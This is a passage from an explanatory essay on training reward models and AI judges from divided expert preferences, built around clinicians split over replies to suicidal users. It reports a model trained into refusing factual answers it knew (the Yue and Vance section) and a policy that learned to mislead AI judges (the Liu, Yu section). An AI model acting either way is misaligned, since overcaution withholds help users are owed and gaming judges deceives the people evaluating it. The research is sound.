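| Gentle or preachy | Gentle | Gentle | 1 | 0.9 |
| Long or short | Short | Long | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average squared error is 0.007. A single function that always picked the majority's choice would have an error of 0.087.

Training needs only the shares, not the clinicians' identities. Halpern and colleagues train a first reward model on the shares, calculate its errors, and train the next model on those errors. If the first model picks the direct reply, it predicts 1 where the label is 0.7, and the error of −0.3 pushes the second model towards the gentle reply. They refit all the weights after adding each model.

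#### What the theorems guarantee

Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with known shares. But an ensemble with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ reward functions, however many people it represents. If we pick $k$ annotators at random and copy their preferences, the squared error in each share averages at most $1/(4k)$, by the sampling-error formula for panels. Some set of 25 annotators must therefore have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, so its shares are typically off by about ten percentage points or less.

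Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove the most extreme outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with people unusually often, without losing too much calibration. However, the definition of an outlier needs care, because too low a threshold can remove a minority view that the soft label was supposed to keep. Suppose the same seven clinicians always outvote the same three. The majority's function disagrees with a randomly chosen clinician 30% of the time on these comparisons, and the minority's does so 70% of the time. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the minority's function is an outlier under a threshold of twice the best function's disagreement rate, but not under a threshold of three times that rate.

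#### How well the ensembles worked

The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, starting from Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. Three datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries) had human raters, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, used scores from models. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single function that always picks a side, and the gains tapered off at around six. The reward models in each ensemble also differed in how they ranked new responses.

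That benchmark is easier to beat than it looks. If the majority's share is $m$, always siding with the majority has a squared error of $(1-m)^2$, and always predicting 50% has an error of $(m-0.5)^2$. The first error exceeds the second by $0.75-m$, so it is larger when the majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so on those averages a judge that predicted 50% for everything would also beat the benchmark. Two functions with opposite rankings and equal weights would make that same prediction. The Reddit result is better evidence, because the average majority there was 84%. But a single Bradley–Terry judge can also predict shares such as 70%, so beating a function that can't doesn't show that several reward models predict shares better than one.

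The ensemble also doesn't show which experts vote together. In the example with two 7 to 3 splits, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 fit if the same three clinicians are in the minority both times, and weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 fit if the two minorities have no clinicians in common. Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated, and anonymous votes aren't enough to choose between them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to find an ensemble that fits. Its members are possible viewpoints, so it would be a mistake to call one of them "the psychiatrists' view".

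### Modelling each expert

To learn which experts tend to agree with each other, a developer has to keep each vote linked to the expert who cast it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, many of which model annotators individually.

The oldest approach, from Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes each item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator is wrong. That suits a blurry X-ray with a known diagnosis, but it would treat the clinicians who prefer the gentle reply as unreliable.

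A second approach gives every annotator a separate output. The ten clinicians would share one language model that reads the replies, and each would have a small final layer that predicts her votes. A third approach represents each annotator as a list of numbers, which the model combines with its representation of the text. This works better with thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. Jury Learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this third approach to predict how a chosen panel would vote. A developer could ask for five psychiatrists and five crisis-line workers, then change the mix and see whether the verdict changes.

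According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful models use partial pooling. These models keep their predictions for a clinician with few votes close to those for her colleagues, and make them more individual as her votes accumulate. Without pooling, a model could treat noise as a personal outlook, which is a real risk because one study in the survey found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

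| What the judge learns | Data it needs | Does it show how far experts divide? | Does it show who sides with whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | Scores | No | No |
| Shares | Anonymous votes | Yes | No |
| A calibrated ensemble | Anonymous votes | Yes | It gives one of many possible answers |
| Individual experts | Votes linked to experts | Yes | Yes, for experts with enough votes |

Models of individual experts cost more to train and raise privacy problems, since a hospital might not want a model that imitates a named clinician. They also generalise poorly to groups, so a judge trained to imitate three psychiatrists won't reliably predict what psychiatrists in general think. Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions based on coarse group labels can turn into stereotypes, and that evidence that demographic information helps is mixed.

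### Averaging with less weight on dissent

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single number but calculates it differently. It turns each rating into a range, so "slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8 and "clearly better" becomes 0.8 to 1. It then estimates the group's consensus, combines the ratings, and uses the result as a soft label in DPO, with the same cross-entropy loss as conservative DPO.

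The combining step ranks raters by their distance from the consensus and gives most of the weight to the middle of that ranking. With four raters and the published settings, the weights are about 7%, 42%, 42% and 7%. If three raters call reply A clearly better and one calls reply B clearly better, a plain average of the midpoints gives A 0.7. This method gives A about 0.83, because the lone dissenter counts for 7% instead of 25%. Pan and colleagues present the method as preserving minority preferences, but in this case it reduces the minority's influence.

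On MultiPref, FGD-Align picked the preferred response in 90% of the pairs on which raters agreed, compared with 79.5% for DPO trained on majority votes. It was also better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 against DPO's 0.75. A third measure, for divided pairs, is less useful because it rewards predictions close to 50%, whatever the true split. On a pair that raters split 7 to 3, a judge that correctly predicted 70% would score 0.8, while one that predicted 50% would score a perfect 1. The untrained model scored 0.920, almost the same as FGD-Align's 0.921.

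### What to do with a judge's 0.7

Suppose a judge gives the direct reply 0.7, and a developer wants to train a chatbot with that verdict. The table assumes that the chatbot was equally likely to send either reply before training and that the penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model is 0.1. Training in the ideal case then multiplies the odds by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$:

| Use of the verdict | Rewards for direct and gentle | Odds of the direct reply afterwards |
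|---|---|---|
| Reward the majority's choice | 1 and 0 | About 22,000 to 1 |
| Use the probability as the reward | 0.7 and 0.3 | About 55 to 1 |
| Leave the comparison out | None | 1 to 1, before any influence from other comparisons |
| Refer it to one clinician | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | About 22,000 to 1 for whichever reply she picks |

#### Rewarding the majority's choice

A cut-off can turn a judge's slight doubt about an answer into outright rejection. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the model earned the reward only if that probability exceeded a cut-off. One strict judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the cut-off was above 0.98.

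The training questions included 12 capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of those right, so it hadn't forgotten them. In another test, changing only the 12 verdicts moved the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The trained model also refused to give most of the answers that its judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they shared the tendency to reject these answers.

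A judge that slightly favours cautious replies about medication could similarly train a chatbot never to discuss it. But these questions had correct answers, and the researchers' one attempt with a different kind of refusal task was inconclusive. The main experiments used only accept-or-reject rewards, so they don't show that using the probability itself as the reward would have prevented the problem.

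#### Scaling the reward

Scaling the reward makes it easier for the penalty for drifting, or another goal, to outweigh a narrow preference. As with soft labels in DPO, using 0.7 as the reward doesn't make a chatbot send the direct reply 70% of the time.

Some training methods, including the one Wu and colleagues used, remove the scale of the rewards by standardising them for each prompt. With two replies, rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 then have the same effect as 1 and 0, or 0.51 and 0.49. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) omits the standardising step of dividing by the spread so that its judge's probabilities keep their scale.

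Their judge estimated the probability that a maths answer was correct, without seeing the right answer. Using these estimates as rewards raised a small model's accuracy on a standard test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. Random rewards added less than one percentage point. When they trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the gain was smaller and the judge was overconfident; its estimates averaged 28% when 17% of answers were correct. Each answer was either right or wrong, so the experiment supports calibrated rewards in general more than rewards based on experts' values.

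Soft labels can also help when the evaluators are models. In *Pref-GUIDE*, which trains policies from real-time human feedback, soft labels based on how many reward models agreed worked consistently better than labels based on their majority vote.

A judge that is accurate on a fixed test may still give unreliable scores when a policy is trained on them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger model, then used them to train policies. One judge scored replies directly using written criteria, and another reasoned first. They agreed with the larger model almost equally well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 and 0.89). Policies trained with the first judge got rising scores from it, but the larger model's scores for them eventually fell. Policies trained with the second scored well with the larger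 model, but one that the researchers inspected had learned to mislead AI judges instead of writing better replies. A judge that predicts how clinicians' votes split on existing replies would still need new votes on the replies that a policy learns to write.

#### Leaving the comparison out

Dropping comparisons on which experts disagree works well if those comparisons are mostly noise. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes training a model on only 1,871 examples that passed a filter for confidence and agreement among AI evaluators. The model did well on several benchmarks, although its responses were slightly less varied.

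Omitting disputed cases still affects how the chatbot handles them, though. If clinicians agree that a direct reply is better in an emergency, and the developer drops the less urgent cases on which they disagree, the chatbot may learn to reply directly to everyone. It would then ignore the minority's view, even though the developer never decided that it should.

#### Referring it to people

Referral helps most when the judge lacks knowledge, as Lail argued, because one more vote can't settle a real 7 to 3 split. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that an uncertain judge first search the web on factual questions, and refer them for human review only if it is still uncertain.

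Judges match people less well on divisive items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply. When the judge chose between two labels, its agreement with the most popular one was 0.93 if all five people agreed and 0.76 if only two did. But sending a divisive item to a single clinician would produce a hard label that depends on which clinician labelled it.

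Reviewing also takes time. In each of Agnihotri and Kapoor's main runs, the judge scored 25,600 answers. If it had referred a tenth of them, at two minutes each, the reviewers would have needed 85 hours per run. It is more practical to refer cases between rounds of training, or before a release, and to send each one to several experts.

### Whose disagreement counts?

The choice of experts can change the answer before anyone trains a model. Suppose the ten clinicians are eight psychiatrists, seven of whom prefer the direct reply, and two crisis-line workers, who both prefer the gentle one. The share preferring the direct reply is 0.7. If the developer gives the two professions equal weight, the share falls to 0.44 and the gentle reply wins. But two people then represent all crisis-line workers, so it would be better to recruit more of them.

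Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, recommend borrowing methods from surveys by defining the population first, setting quotas for each group, and reweighting the answers if some groups are too small. But these methods don't determine which population is right. For replies to suicidal users, the population could be psychiatrists, everyone who works with people in crisis, or a panel that includes people who have been suicidal themselves. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreements between annotator pools about individual items that don't show up in small leaderboards. A developer who compares only chatbots' overall rankings could therefore miss the effect of the panel.

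#### Should a warning count for more than one vote?

There is a good argument for giving extra weight to a minority that sees a danger. Suppose the direct reply does one unit of good if the seven clinicians are right and ten units of harm if the three are right. If the chance that the three are right is 30%, the expected result is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2.3$, so the chatbot should send the gentle reply. But three votes in ten don't mean a 30% chance of being right, because the three may know something the others missed, or may all have learned the same outdated rule.

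Giving every expert a veto would reject too many good replies. If each of ten clinicians mistakenly objects to 5% of good replies, and their mistakes are independent, about 40% of good replies will receive at least one objection. Requiring two objections would reduce the share rejected to about 9%. In a small panel, it is hard to tell whether a lone objection is a valid warning or a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that with three annotators, a 2 to 1 split could mean that one of them misread the post.

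Xu and colleagues suggest measuring minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is than under the policy that suits it best. If three clinicians would lose four points each from the direct reply and seven would lose one point each from the gentle one, a rule that protects the worst-off group chooses the gentle reply. But experts who knew the rule could get the reply they prefer by exaggerating their losses. It seems safer to ask about danger separately, require a reason, and have other experts check it than to give alarmed experts extra weight in the label.

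#### Variation as an end in itself

Most arguments for soft labels are that they make judges better calibrated or policies better behaved. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement even without these practical benefits, because it reflects the variety of human values. They call this a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, and want developers to publish each annotator's preferences instead of a combined label.

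This argument is more convincing for values than for facts. If clinicians disagree about how to balance warmth against clarity, a developer has no obvious right to discard one side's view. If they disagree about whether a direct question increases the risk of suicide, better evidence could show that one side is wrong, leaving little reason to keep training on its answer. Xu and colleagues exclude errors from the variation they want to protect, but they admit that errors are hard to identify reliably.

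A chatbot also has to send a reply. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use an ensemble, such as showing the user a range of answers or letting the user choose a viewpoint. Neither seems suitable for someone in crisis, and Halpern and colleagues caution that matching people's preferences may be wrong for highly contested or sensitive issues.

For cases that need one decision, Xu and colleagues propose copying the courts, which issue a binding ruling and publish the dissents. A judge could rule for the direct reply and record that 70% of clinicians preferred it, while the others feared a blunt question would end the conversation. The chatbot would still send the direct reply, but if users then started leaving as soon as they read it, the developer would already have an explanation to test.
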